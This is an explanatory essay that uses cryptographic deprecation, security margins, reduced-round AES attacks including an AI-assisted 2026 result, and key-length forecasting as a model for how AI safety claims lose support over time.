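# Cryptographic Algorithm Deprecation as a Model for Managing AI Safety Claims

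## What a cryptographic security claim says and why it weakens

Cryptographic algorithm deprecation is the planned retirement of algorithms that protect data and communications. Standards bodies and software makers often begin it while an algorithm still works, because they expect attacks to improve and replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now publish safety claims that also lose support over time, and deprecation is one possible model for managing them.

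The expectation behind the practice has a well-known wording: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and writer, has repeated it for years, but his attribution has varied. He called it an old saying inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1* (2005). Six months later, in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (2005), he said more cautiously that he had heard it came from inside the NSA, and he did so again in *New Attack on AES* (2011). He called it "the cryptographer's adage" in *Another New AES Attack*, without attributing it to the NSA. In *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis* (2013), he again linked the saying to the NSA but changed the wording to "Cryptanalysis always gets better. It never gets worse."

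None of these passages names a speaker, a document or a date, so the attribution to the NSA is hearsay from one well-placed writer. The idea holds without it, because once someone publishes a working method, everyone has it and the next team starts from there. Schneier (2002) had already said in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, without mentioning the NSA, that if a new attack really worked, it could only get better.

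### Ciphers, hash functions, public keys and signatures

Cryptographers build protocols from a small set of basic algorithms called primitives. One such primitive, a cipher, scrambles a message using a secret key, and anyone with the same key can unscramble it. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the US government's standard cipher, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. A key of n bits is a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2^n possible keys. An attacker can always try them one by one, which is called a brute-force attack.

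A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. SHA-1, an American standard from 1995, produces 160-bit values. Hoffman and Schneier explain in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (2005) that for a perfect hash function with L-bit values, finding another message with the same value as a given one takes about 2^L attempts. Finding a collision, which is any two messages that share a value, takes only about 2^(L/2). Collisions are easier to find because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of messages. After 2^80 SHA-1 computations, an attacker has about 2^159 pairs, each with one chance in 2^160 of matching, which gives a fair chance of a collision.

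Public-key encryption uses two keys. The owner publishes one, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other, the only key that can decrypt it. Two strangers can then communicate without first agreeing on a secret. RSA, the best-known scheme, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors.

A digital signature also uses a key pair. The private key produces the signature, and the public key lets anyone check it. Signing software normally signs a document's hash value instead of the whole document, so a collision between two documents makes a signature on one valid for the other. In Hoffman and Schneier's example, a fraudster prepares two promises with the same hash value, one to pay $10 and one to pay $10,000, gets the victim to sign the $10 promise, and moves the signature to the $10,000 one.

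### The parts of a security claim

"AES is secure" is shorthand for a claim that a primitive with a given key length resists a given attacker up to a given amount of work. The full claim might be that AES with a random, secret 128-bit key resists an attacker who has ordinary computers and is trying to find the key, up to about 2^128 operations.

A security claim should specify the attacker's goal. SHA-1's design allows 80 bits of strength against an attacker who wants any collision (two inputs with the same hash) and 160 bits against one who must match the hash of a given document, so a single figure for SHA-1 means little. The claim should also specify the attacker's access. One attack on a shortened, 11-round version of AES-256 takes 2^70 time, which Schneier called almost practical, but it requires messages encrypted under several keys related in a specific way. An attacker can't get such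 messages from a system that picks its keys independently and at random. Cryptographers call the stated assumptions about an attacker's abilities, knowledge and resources a threat model.

Security claims also come with conditions on how the algorithm is used. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the federal government's cryptographic standards, rates the strength an algorithm can provide if the key is correctly generated (Barker and Roginsky, 2024, *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a NIST draft). A later draft, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), notes that people often break the rules for generating and handling keys, and that careless programming can leak information about a key. A product can fail in these ways while the claim about its cipher remains true.

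As Schneier explained in 2002, cryptographers use the word "attack" for any method faster than brute force, however impractical. Engineers use it for a method that works now or might within a few years. Cryptographers can therefore be right to call an algorithm "broken" even when it is still safe for a bank to use.

### Security strength in numbers

Security strength is the estimated work required by the best known attack, measured in bits, where n bits means about 2^n operations. NIST's full term is "estimated maximum security strength". The figure is a maximum because an undiscovered attack may require less work.

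Strength can fall well short of key length. Barker and Barker list AES with a 128-bit key at 128 bits of strength, but RSA needs a 3,072-bit key to reach the same strength and a 15,360-bit key to reach 256 bits. RSA needs longer keys because attackers can use factoring methods, which are far faster than trying every key.

Because every extra bit doubles the work, the numbers are hard to picture. Take a machine that performs a trillion operations a second. The quantity 2^56 is about 7.2 × 10^16, and dividing by 10^12 gives 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. The same division for larger exponents, and for a million such machines working together, gives these times:

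| Work | One trillion operations a second | A million such machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2^56 | 20 hours | 0.07 seconds |
| 2^80 | 38,000 years | 14 days |
| 2^128 | 1.1 × 10^19 years | 1.1 × 10^13 years |

The time in the last entry is still nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A trillion keys a second is a modest assumption for a determined group. According to Schneier, the volunteer project distributed.net finished searching a 64-bit key space in 2002, after 1,757 days and with 331,252 participants. It averaged no more than about 120 billion keys a second, using the spare time of computers now more than twenty years old.

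### How a claim loses strength

According to Barker and Roginsky, NIST plans for changes of algorithm because new cryptanalysis (the study of how to break ciphers) appears, ordinary computers grow more powerful, and quantum computers are emerging. These developments affect different parts of the security claim.

As computation gets cheaper, the same number of bits gives less protection. Schneier estimated in 2005 that the distributed.net search would by then have taken a quarter of the time or a quarter of the machines. That is two doublings of computing power in about three years, or one bit every eighteen months. If that pace held, an attacker who could perform 2^80 operations would need another 72 years to be able to perform 2^128. This kind of weakening is slow and fairly regular, so planners can allow for it in advance.

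Better methods reduce the number of operations an attack needs, and they don't appear on a schedule. In February 2005 three Chinese cryptographers showed how to find SHA-1 collisions in 2^69 operations instead of 2^80. Schneier reported that by August one of the three, Xiaoyun Wang, had lowered this to 2^63 with Andrew Yao and Frances Yao. At a trillion operations a second, the time needed fell from 38,000 years to 19 years and then to 107 days. If hardware speed doubled every eighteen months, the same reduction would have taken more than 25 years.

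More recent drops have been steeper. *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI company, used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK-256, a small test version of a proposed signature scheme. The attack cut Anthropic's estimate of the work required from 2^64 to 2^38 operations. The released program takes an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At a trillion simple steps a second, 2^38 steps would take less than a third of a second, so an "operation" in that estimate must involve much more work than one processor step. Comparisons between attacks on different algorithms therefore need the caution in Barker and Barker's phrase "operations of some kind".

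A changed threat model replaces the attacker in the claim. Quantum computers are the usual example. A large enough one could quickly break the common public-key algorithms at any key length, while it would in effect halve the key length of a cipher such as AES, as Schneier wrote in 2013. So RSA with a 3,072-bit key and AES with a 128-bit key are equally strong against ordinary computers but very unequal against quantum ones. Barker and Barker accept that this calls into question the use of a single number for strength. Their draft keeps the bit figures for ordinary computers and adds five categories, each of which compares the computing resources needed for an attack with those needed for a standard task, such as searching the keys of AES-128. RSA does not meet the requirements of even the lowest category.

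The algorithm itself stays the same while its security claim weakens. SHA-1 returns the same 160 bits for the same message today as it did in 1995. In 2005, people lowered their estimate of how much computation an attack would take. The news came from a conference announcement, and inspecting a running system would not have revealed it.

Experts with the same evidence have disagreed about how quickly users should respond. The NSA saying doesn't settle the question, because it gives no timescale for attacks to improve. Hoffman and Schneier recorded their own disagreement in the document they wrote together. Schneier cited the saying and wanted everyone to start moving to SHA-256, a stronger hash function, before a panic set in. Hoffman answered that the collision attacks had no discernible effect on real protocols, that it was unclear which replacement would last, and that every change of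 algorithm leaves some systems unable to communicate with each other. He added that he would change his mind if practical attacks appeared first.

### Failed attacks and proofs

The figure of 2^128 for AES comes from the fact that many capable people have looked for a method better than brute force and found none that reduces the work by a useful amount. Proving that no better method exists would require ruling out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. No one can do that for any cipher in everyday use, and such a proof would settle some of the hardest open questions in computer science. This is why, as MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), attempts by the best-equipped people to break cryptography are the only thing that would make us trust it more.

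This is real evidence, but its weight depends on who tried, how hard they tried, and whether they would have told anyone what they found. Schneier recalled that when the NSA altered its hash function in 1995 to produce SHA-1, it cited a weakness that it declined to explain. For some time, at least the NSA had known more about the old version than the published estimates showed.

Claimed attacks can also be wrong. In 2002 the cryptographers Courtois and Pieprzyk proposed a technique that, combined with another team's way of writing AES as equations, seemed to break the cipher in about 2^100 operations. Nobody could run a computation that large to check. Schneier doubted that anyone then alive would learn whether the attack worked, and feared it might be improved to around 2^80. Barker and Barker still credit AES-128 with 128 bits of security 23 years later, which they could hardly do if the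 attack had held up. The maxim that attacks do not get worse therefore applies only to attacks that work, and many announced attacks turn out not to work.

A security proof in cryptography is usually only a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people assume to be hard. The encryption scheme that Michael Rabin devised in the 1970s has a short one. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes, and encrypting a message means squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N. Anyone with a machine that could undo this, by finding square roots modulo N, could also factor N. They would pick a random number r, square it modulo N, and give the machine the result. That square generally has four roots, and the machine's input is the same whichever of them was r, so half the time it returns a root s that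 is neither r nor N − r. In that case the greatest common divisor of r − s and N is one of the secret primes.

With N = 77 and r = 10, the square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. If the machine returns 45, whose square also leaves 23, the difference is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7. A machine that can decrypt Rabin messages can therefore be used to factor N, so breaking the scheme is hard if factoring is hard. RSA has no such proof. Factoring N breaks RSA, but nobody has shown that an attacker has to factor N to break it.

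The proof lets researchers direct their attacks at a few old problems instead of at hundreds of separate schemes. Each failed attempt on factoring then counts as evidence for every scheme whose security reduces to it. But the hardness of the problem is itself an assumption, and it rests on failed attempts just as the strength of AES does. The reduction can also weaken the guarantee. If it takes 2^20 times as long as the attack it converts, a problem with 128 bits of hardness guarantees only 108 bits for the scheme. And the proof covers only the attacker it describes, so it offers no protection against one who reads the key from a badly written program.

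A security proof remains valid when confidence in the hardness of its underlying problem drops, but it gives less assurance. In late 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that in theory speeds up solving some lattice problems, which underlie two NIST standards meant to resist quantum computers. The algorithm is far slower than existing attacks at the key sizes in use, and the standards did not change, but Anthropic said its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices had fallen, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

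### AI safety claims and safety cases

An AI safety claim is a statement, supported by evidence, that an AI system will not cause a specific harm under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that a model with certain filters gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon, and support this with the results of tests in which people tried to get such help. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, and it normally contains several such claims. As with cryptographic claims, much of the evidence consists of failed attempts to make the system cause harm, and it can go out of date even if the system stays the same.

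## Security margins and the evidence that sets them

AES is a block cipher, meaning it encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, in this case 16 bytes. It scrambles each block by repeating a short sequence of steps called a round. AES-128 has 10 rounds, AES-192 has 12 and AES-256 has 14.

*Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini) describes four steps in a round of AES. The cipher replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, moves the bytes to new positions, mixes them in groups of four, and combines the result with bytes derived from the key. If two blocks differ in a single byte, the difference spreads to four bytes after one round and to all sixteen after two. Each later round makes the remaining patterns harder to find.

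Encryption time grows in proportion to the number of rounds in a cipher, and designers have no formula for how many are enough. Analysts therefore attack shortened versions of the cipher to see how many rounds they can break. The security margin is the difference between the number of rounds the best known attack can break and the number used in practice. For AES-128, useful attacks cover seven of the ten rounds.

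### What an extra round costs

The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson regards a reduced-round attack as a negative result, because it shows that skilled people tried to break the full cipher and failed. In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson (2019) considers an algorithm with no published attacks the worst case. The table below adds the 2026 result for seven rounds to figures from that paper and from his slides for a talk of the same name.

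| Rounds of AES-128 | Work, in encryptions | Encrypted messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^16.5 | 2^15 |
| 6 | 2^44 | 2^35 |
| 7 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | 2^105 |
| 10 (full cipher) | 2^126.1 | 2^88 |

Going from five rounds to six makes encryption 20 percent slower and multiplies the attacker's work by about 190 million. Going from six to seven slows encryption by another 17 percent and multiplies the attacker's work by more than 35 trillion. Longer keys also add far more work for the attacker than for the user. AES-256 has 40 percent more rounds than AES-128 and 2^128 times as many keys. Designers can therefore add rounds beyond the point that any attack has reached without slowing encryption much.

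Most progress in attacking AES has reduced the work required without extending attacks to more rounds. The work needed to attack five rounds fell from 2^45 in 1998 to 2^16.5 in 2019. Seven rounds have been the practical limit of research since about 2000. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) called improving on the seven-round attacks one of the hardest challenges in the field for more than a decade.

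### The 2026 attack on seven rounds

In July 2026, Nasr and Carlini of Anthropic published an attack on seven-round AES-128 that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. It builds on Derbez, Fouque and Jean's 2013 paper *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, which brought the data, time and memory needed to attack seven rounds below 2^100. Both are meet-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker computes forward from the message and backward from its encrypted form, and looks for a match in between.

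The method relies on a pattern that remains after four rounds. If 256 blocks are identical except in one byte, which takes all 256 values, and they are encrypted for four rounds, the first bytes of the results form a list. A list of 256 bytes can take 2^2048 forms, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. With carefully selected messages, the attacker needs to consider only about 2^88 and can store a description of each in a table ahead of time. The attacker then guesses the relevant key bytes in the three outer rounds, undoes those rounds, and looks up the resulting list in the table. A match means the guess is probably right.

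In the 2013 version, one of the guessed bytes lay just behind an S-box, so the attacker had to try all 256 values of it. But the S-box is not an arbitrary table. It takes the inverse of each byte in a number system with 256 elements and then applies a fixed, simple transformation. Mythos used this to relate the two sides of the attack. If d is a difference in the stored list and g the matching value computed from the encrypted messages, then

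g = s² · d⁻¹ ⊕ s

where s is an unknown byte that is the same for the whole list, and ⊕ is bitwise addition. Adding two values of g cancels the separate s, since s ⊕ s = 0. Dividing one such sum by another cancels s². The two sides hold their lists in different orders, so the real calculation first raises the sums to fixed powers and adds them up over all pairs. The result is a fingerprint that both sides can compute without knowing s, and one lookup replaces 256.

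This cuts the number of fingerprints from 2^96 to 2^88, but each one takes longer to compute. In the simplest version, the extra computation cancelled the entire gain. After several optimisations, Nasr and Carlini estimated that the attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions, depending on how one counts, compared with 2^99 for the 2013 attack. The improvement is a constant factor of about 200 to 800.

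The improved attack is no closer to being practical, because the attacker still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. These are messages that the attacker picks and the victim encrypts under a single key. Transmitting that much data at a terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that data remains the bottleneck. They also give a variant that balances data, time and memory, lowering the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3.

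Nobody can run a computation of 2^89 encryptions, so the evidence for the attack is indirect. The researchers ran the whole attack on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. On full-size seven-round AES, they recovered 50 out of 50 planted keys, but only after supplying the table entry and message pair that a real attacker would have to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the discovery took about a week and $100,000 of model use, and that two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month checking it.

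Academic cryptographers provided some support a day after the announcement. A preprint by Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, also speeds up the 2013 attack by exploiting the inverse in the S-box. The result makes it more likely that this part of the cipher offers a shortcut, though it does not confirm Anthropic's exact figures.

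### Breaks on paper

By the strictest definition, AES-128 has no security margin left. The biclique attack that Bogdanov and colleagues published in 2011 finds the key of the full ten-round cipher in 2^126.1 operations, which is less than four times faster than brute force and still far from practical. The attack also requires 2^88 encrypted messages, and Aumasson judges that it effectively takes more work than brute force.

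Operation counts can make an attack look better than it is, because they leave out the memory it needs. Aumasson describes an attack on a 128-bit key that takes 2^100 steps and 2^99 units of memory. Anyone with the resources for that much memory could build processors instead, and only 2^28 of them would finish a brute-force search in the same time as the attack.

He proposes four labels to make the distinction clearer to outsiders. An algorithm is "analyzed" if the best attack is no better than brute force once all the resources it needs are counted, and "attacked" if the attack is better but still impossible, such as one that takes 2^220 steps against a 256-bit key. It is "wounded" if the attack takes around 2^100 steps, where further improvements might make it practical, and "broken" at around 2^80. Only the last two labels might justify replacing the algorithm. Judged by time alone, seven-round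 AES would now count as wounded, but the attack also needs 2^105 messages and a table with 2^88 entries, so it is far from practical.

### Open designs and public competitions

A margin means little unless capable people have tried to reduce it, and they can do so only if they know the design. Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from the nineteenth century, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. One reason is that users can change a leaked key quickly, but if security depends on a secret design, a leak forces them to replace every device that contains it. Publishing the design also lets outsiders test the designers' claims.

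NIST selected AES through a public competition. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen submitted their cipher, Rijndael, in 1998 with an analysis of attacks on its shortened versions. Other cryptographers then attacked it and its rivals in public, and NIST announced in 2000 that it had chosen Rijndael. According to Aumasson, some candidates in later contests, for the SHA-3 hash function and for ciphers that also detect tampering, dropped out partly for lack of outside analysis.

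Open design also influenced the S-box. Nasr and Carlini note that Daemen and Rijmen built it from a formula because this gives provably strong resistance to differential cryptanalysis, a major family of attacks based on tracking how differences between messages spread. A formula also reassures outsiders that the designers have not hidden a trapdoor in an arbitrary-looking table. The 2026 attack exploits this formula to remove one guess. It cannot remove a second because all the other key bytes in the attack pass through the mixing step, which destroys the simple relation between d and g.

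Other ciphers have received much less scrutiny than AES. LEA, a standard cipher for low-power devices, has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 messages and 2^86 units of work. Anthropic reports that Mythos found an attack on 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs on a desktop computer within hours. The company calls this result preliminary, but it can check the attack by running it. Both attacks cover 13 rounds, so a margin counted in rounds would stay the same even though breaking those rounds has gone from impractical to easy. A margin in rounds can therefore look safe simply because few people have worked on the cipher.

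### The dispute over excessive margins

Aumasson argues in *Too Much Crypto* that many algorithms have more rounds than the evidence warrants. Designers choose the number at the start, when they know least about possible attacks and fear elimination from a competition. Keccak's designers increased the number of rounds in what became SHA-3 from 18 to 24 after other researchers found an irregularity in the 18-round version, though its practical importance was unclear. Years of analysis may show that attacks are levelling off, but hardly anyone proposes a lower number, because people with the expertise to do so have little incentive to promote faster cryptography. The extra rounds use time and energy, while real attackers get in through software bugs and badly managed keys.

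Aumasson's proposals vary a good deal between algorithms. In the table, ChaCha is a cipher that protects much web traffic, and BLAKE2b is a hash function he helped design.

| Algorithm | Rounds in use | Rounds attacked by 2019 | Proposed rounds | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 1.1× |
| BLAKE2b | 12 | 2.75 (matching a given hash) | 8 | 1.5× |
| ChaCha | 20 | 7 | 8 | 2.5× |
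| SHA-3 | 24 | 5 (practical collisions) | 10 | 2.4× |

Schneier took the opposite view in a 2009 passage that Aumasson quotes. He wrote that if analysts can break n rounds, the designer should use 2n or 3n, and he suggested raising AES-128 to 16 rounds. ChaCha's designer, Daniel J. Bernstein, predicted in 2007 that future cryptographers would regard even 128-bit keys as uncomfortably risky. Others accept smaller margins without going as far as Aumasson. The cryptographer Samuel Neves wrote in a mailing-list message that attacks on ChaCha seem to stall at eight rounds, and he considered 12 rounds a reasonable margin, still somewhat better than that of AES. *Our comments on Rijndael-256-256 and similar ciphers*, a comment to NIST, calculates that the seven-round attacks on AES would carry over to 14 rounds of a larger cipher, and recommends 18 rounds.

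Designers have already tried using fewer rounds, with mixed results. The Keccak team halved the rounds to 12 in a faster variant called KangarooTwelve, pointing out that published collision attacks reached only six. BLAKE3, which has fewer rounds than its predecessor BLAKE2, is now part of widely used software such as the Rust programming language's package manager, according to *Too Much Crypto explained*, a summary that a language model drafted and Aumasson edited. But the first version of Kravatte, another member of the Keccak family, used as few as four rounds in some places. Its designers aimed for 128 bits of security, but analysts found an attack in which no requirement exceeded about 2^65.

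Mythos provided a new test of Aumasson's forecast that attacks on the major ciphers would level off. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may matter more than the attack it did find. That failure is only modest evidence for his forecast. It comes from one model and a short search, and the early runs stopped because AES seemed too well studied. Bao and colleagues also remark that the usefulness of the S-box's inverse for this kind of attack had "surprisingly remained unexamined", even though AES is the most heavily studied cipher in the world.

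Still, none of the 2026 work reaches eight rounds of AES-128, so Aumasson's nine-round version would keep a margin of two rounds. His case is weaker for ChaCha, where eight rounds would leave a margin of only one. A wide margin also gives users warning, because when an attack reaches one more round, they can prepare a replacement while the full cipher still protects them. Aumasson gives little weight to this benefit, which matters most for algorithms that take years to replace.

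### Attacks that extra rounds do not stop

Some attacks work equally well no matter how many rounds a cipher has. A slide attack, for example, works on a cipher whose rounds are all identical, including the key material. The attacker looks for two encryptions, one running exactly one round behind the other, and then needs to solve only a single round to learn about the key. AES avoids this problem by using different key material in each round.

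Aumasson limits his optimism to ciphers and hash functions, because public-key schemes depend on mathematical structure that a new idea can suddenly undermine. He cites a class of elliptic curves whose estimated strength fell from 128 bits to 59. The signature scheme HAWK could regain its strength by doubling its key size, but it would lose much of its appeal. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, another candidate in NIST's search for algorithms that resist quantum computers.

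## Key-length schedules and forecasts of attacker computing power

Only a longer key protects a cipher against an attacker who tries every key. Extra rounds guard against better attacks on the cipher's design, but they do almost nothing against this one. The key length needed depends on how much computing attackers will be able to buy while the data must stay secret, so cryptographers have drawn up tables that give a minimum length for each year.

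### Pricing the attacker

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher before AES, dates from 1977 and has a 56-bit key. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) calculates what different attackers would have to spend to find such a key.

They based their estimates on chip prices. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that its owner can configure for one task, cost about $400 mounted on a card and could test 30 million DES keys a second. An attacker with $10,000 could buy 25 of them and test 750 million keys a second. On average, a search finds the key after testing half of the 2^56 possible keys, which at that rate takes 48 million seconds, or 556 days. Custom chips were much better value, at $10 each for 200 million keys a second, but that price was available only to buyers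 who could pay for the design and a large production run.

| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | Average time to find a DES key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $400 | One FPGA | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGAs | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
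| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

A 75-bit key has 19 more bits than a DES key, so the work doubles 19 times. The agency would need about 70 days instead of 12 seconds, at a cost of $19 million per key. For data that must stay secret for 20 years, the group applied Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the computing available at a given price doubles every 18 months. That gives just over 13 doublings in 20 years, so the group added about 14 bits and recommended at least 90.

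Blaze and colleagues also applied the rule to earlier years. A 56-bit key in 1975, when the government proposed DES, gave about as much protection as a 70-bit key did in 1995. Critics in the 1970s estimated that a $20 million machine could find one DES key a day. According to Blaze and colleagues, a 61-bit key would have put that attack just out of reach.

These are minimum lengths, because the calculation assumes that nobody finds a faster method than trying every key. The group called this assumption rash and noted that many cryptographers would at least double the length, which takes little extra computation. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, supported the meeting that produced the report, when US policy generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys. Its members had a commercial interest in the result, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Two French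 students had also just found a 40-bit key in a few days using their school's idle computers.

### The Lenstra–Verheul formula

The 1996 advice depends on a judgement about how much the richest attacker would spend. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, which Lenstra and Verheul first published in 2000, instead gives a formula into which readers can put their own assumptions.

Lenstra and Verheul's model starts from the last year in which the user was willing to trust DES. They chose 1982 by default, because the government had planned to review DES every five years and they assumed it was good enough for business during the first five. They didn't claim it was unbreakable. A 1980 estimate put a machine that could find a key in two days at $50 million, which some organisations could afford even then.

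They then assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, or two-thirds of a doubling a year. Attackers' budgets double every ten years, in line with the growth of the American economy in current dollars, which adds a tenth of a doubling a year. Each doubling of the attacker's computing power calls for one more bit of key, so the minimum length in year y is

56 + (2/3 + 1/10) × (y − 1982), or about 56 + 0.77 × (y − 1982) bits.

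For 2010, 28 years of growth add 21.5 bits, for a total of 77.5, which rounds up to 78. For 2026, 44 years add 33.7 bits, for a total of 89.7, which rounds up to 90. The added 33.7 bits correspond to an attacker with about 14 billion times as much computing power as in 1982.

The key length should be chosen for the year when the data no longer needs to be secret. A company that bought a system in 2006 to keep data secret for 20 years should have used the 90 bits listed for 2026 instead of the 75 listed for 2006.

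Other assumptions give noticeably different key lengths. Someone who trusted DES until 1995 can use the table's entry for 13 years earlier, which lowers the 2026 figure to 80 bits. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years instead of every 18 months, the 2026 figure would be 83 bits. Lenstra and Verheul print exact values for every year but warn that the precision is misleading.

Blaze and colleagues also recommended longer keys than Lenstra and Verheul did. For 2016, they recommended 90 bits, while the Lenstra–Verheul formula gives 83. The gap already existed in 1996, when the figures were 75 and 67. Both groups used the same version of Moore's law, but Blaze and colleagues wanted to stop an agency with a $300 million budget, while Lenstra and Verheul wanted to preserve the protection DES had given businesses in 1982.

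### Why public keys need a second forecast

For ciphers, Lenstra and Verheul assumed that users would replace any design found to have a shortcut, so they only had to forecast computing power. They couldn't assume this for RSA, because factoring methods had improved steadily since the early 1970s and users had responded by lengthening their keys.

The fastest published method was the number field sieve, which John Pollard invented in 1988. The work it needs to factor a number n grows roughly in proportion to

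L(n) = e^(1.9229 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

The formula predicts the actual number of operations poorly. For a 512-bit number it gives 2 × 10^19, but the team that factored one in August 1999 needed fewer than 3 × 10^17. Lenstra and Verheul therefore used it only to compare one key length with another, and took the 1999 result as their reference point.

That result took less than 10,000 Mips years. A Mips year is the amount of computing a VAX 11/780 minicomputer does in a year. An ordinary PC in 1999 did about 450 times as much. Finding a DES key takes about 500,000 Mips years.

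Lenstra and Verheul assumed that new factoring methods would also halve the work every 18 months, because over the previous 25 years better methods had sped up factoring about as much as faster hardware had. As a check, they replaced the 1999 reference point with factorings from 1988 and 1994, and the table hardly changed.

The calculation for 2026 goes as follows:

1. The first formula puts 7.1 × 10^15 Mips years out of an attacker's reach in 2026. This is 7.1 × 10^11 times the cost of the 1999 factoring.
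2. Twenty-seven years of better methods, with a halving every 18 months, make factoring 2^18, or about 262,000, times cheaper.
3. The key must therefore be about 1.9 × 10^17 times as hard to factor as a 512-bit number, if one measures both by the 1999 method. L(n) reaches that ratio at 2,236 bits.

Without the second step, a key of about 1,530 bits would be enough. The forecast of mathematical progress therefore adds about 700 bits to the recommended key.

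Lenstra and Verheul had no trend to extend for elliptic-curve schemes, which are public-key schemes that calculate with points on a curve. The best general attack on them dates from 1978, and researchers had since made it only slightly faster and learned to spread it over many computers. The table therefore gives two key lengths for 2026: 170 bits if attacks do not improve, and 205 if they improve as fast as factoring. Lenstra and Verheul doubted that progress would be so gradual, and feared that any real advance might break the schemes completely. In the 1980s, a new type of attack had done this to a popular family of public-key schemes based on the knapsack problem.

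### Current recommendations

Giry's website *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (2020) collects advice from several bodies, including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and ECRYPT, a European network of cryptographers. The table below combines his figures with the 128-bit level from Barker and Barker's NIST guide. The latest final edition of that guide dates from May 2020, and the 2025 draft gives the same equivalents for 112 bits.

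| Recommendation | Cipher key | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenstra and Verheul, for 2026 | 90 | 2,236 | 170 |
| Lenstra's later update, for 2026 | 86 | 1,569 or 1,855 | 171 |
| NIST, 2019–2030 | 112 | 2,048 | 224 |
| NIST, 128-bit level | 128 | 3,072 | 256 |
| BSI, 2023–2026 | 128 | 3,000 | 250 |
| ECRYPT, 2018–2028 | 128 | 3,072 | 256 |

For ciphers, the official figures are 22 to 38 bits above the Lenstra–Verheul figure for 2026. The formula doesn't reach 112 bits until 2055 or 128 bits until about 2076, so a forecast of computing power alone can't explain the official figures. One practical reason for them is that AES has no key shorter than 128 bits. The change history in BSI's *Kryptographische Verfahren* (2023) shows that the agency had actually set its minimum strength for the years after 2022 at 120 bits.

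RSA keys have a much smaller safety margin. A 2,048-bit key passes the Lenstra–Verheul test for 2022 but not for 2023, although NIST's schedule accepts it until 2030. Lenstra and Verheul calculated that tripling the length of an RSA key makes encryption and signature checking 9 times slower, and decryption and signing 27 times slower. SOG-IS, a group of European government bodies, has been stricter than NIST. It recommends RSA keys of at least 3,000 bits and accepted shorter ones in older systems only until the end of 2025, according to Portail Qualité's *New version of the SOG-IS Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms published*.

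Official bodies also forecast less far ahead than Lenstra and Verheul, whose table runs to 2050. BSI's *Kryptographische Vorgaben für Projekte der Bundesregierung* (2020), which sets rules for federal projects, forecast seven years ahead, to the end of 2026, and marked methods that might remain acceptable for longer as "2026+". NIST (2025) has removed the dates from its key-management draft and refers readers to its separate transition guidance, so it can change a deadline without revising the strength tables.

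All these figures assume that attackers use ordinary computers. Lenstra and Verheul left out quantum computers because it was unclear whether anyone could build a large one. The US and German plans listed in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC* now restrict RSA and elliptic-curve schemes in the 2030s, whatever the key length.

### How accurate the forecasts were

One way to test the Lenstra–Verheul table is to compare the last year it lists a key length as adequate with the year someone publicly broke a key of that length.

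| Key | Last adequate year | Public break | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 56 bits | 1982 | 1997 | 15 |
| RSA, 429 bits | 1982 | 1994 | 12 |
| RSA, 512 bits | 1986 | 1999 | 13 |
| Cipher with a 64-bit key | 1992 | 2002 | 10 |

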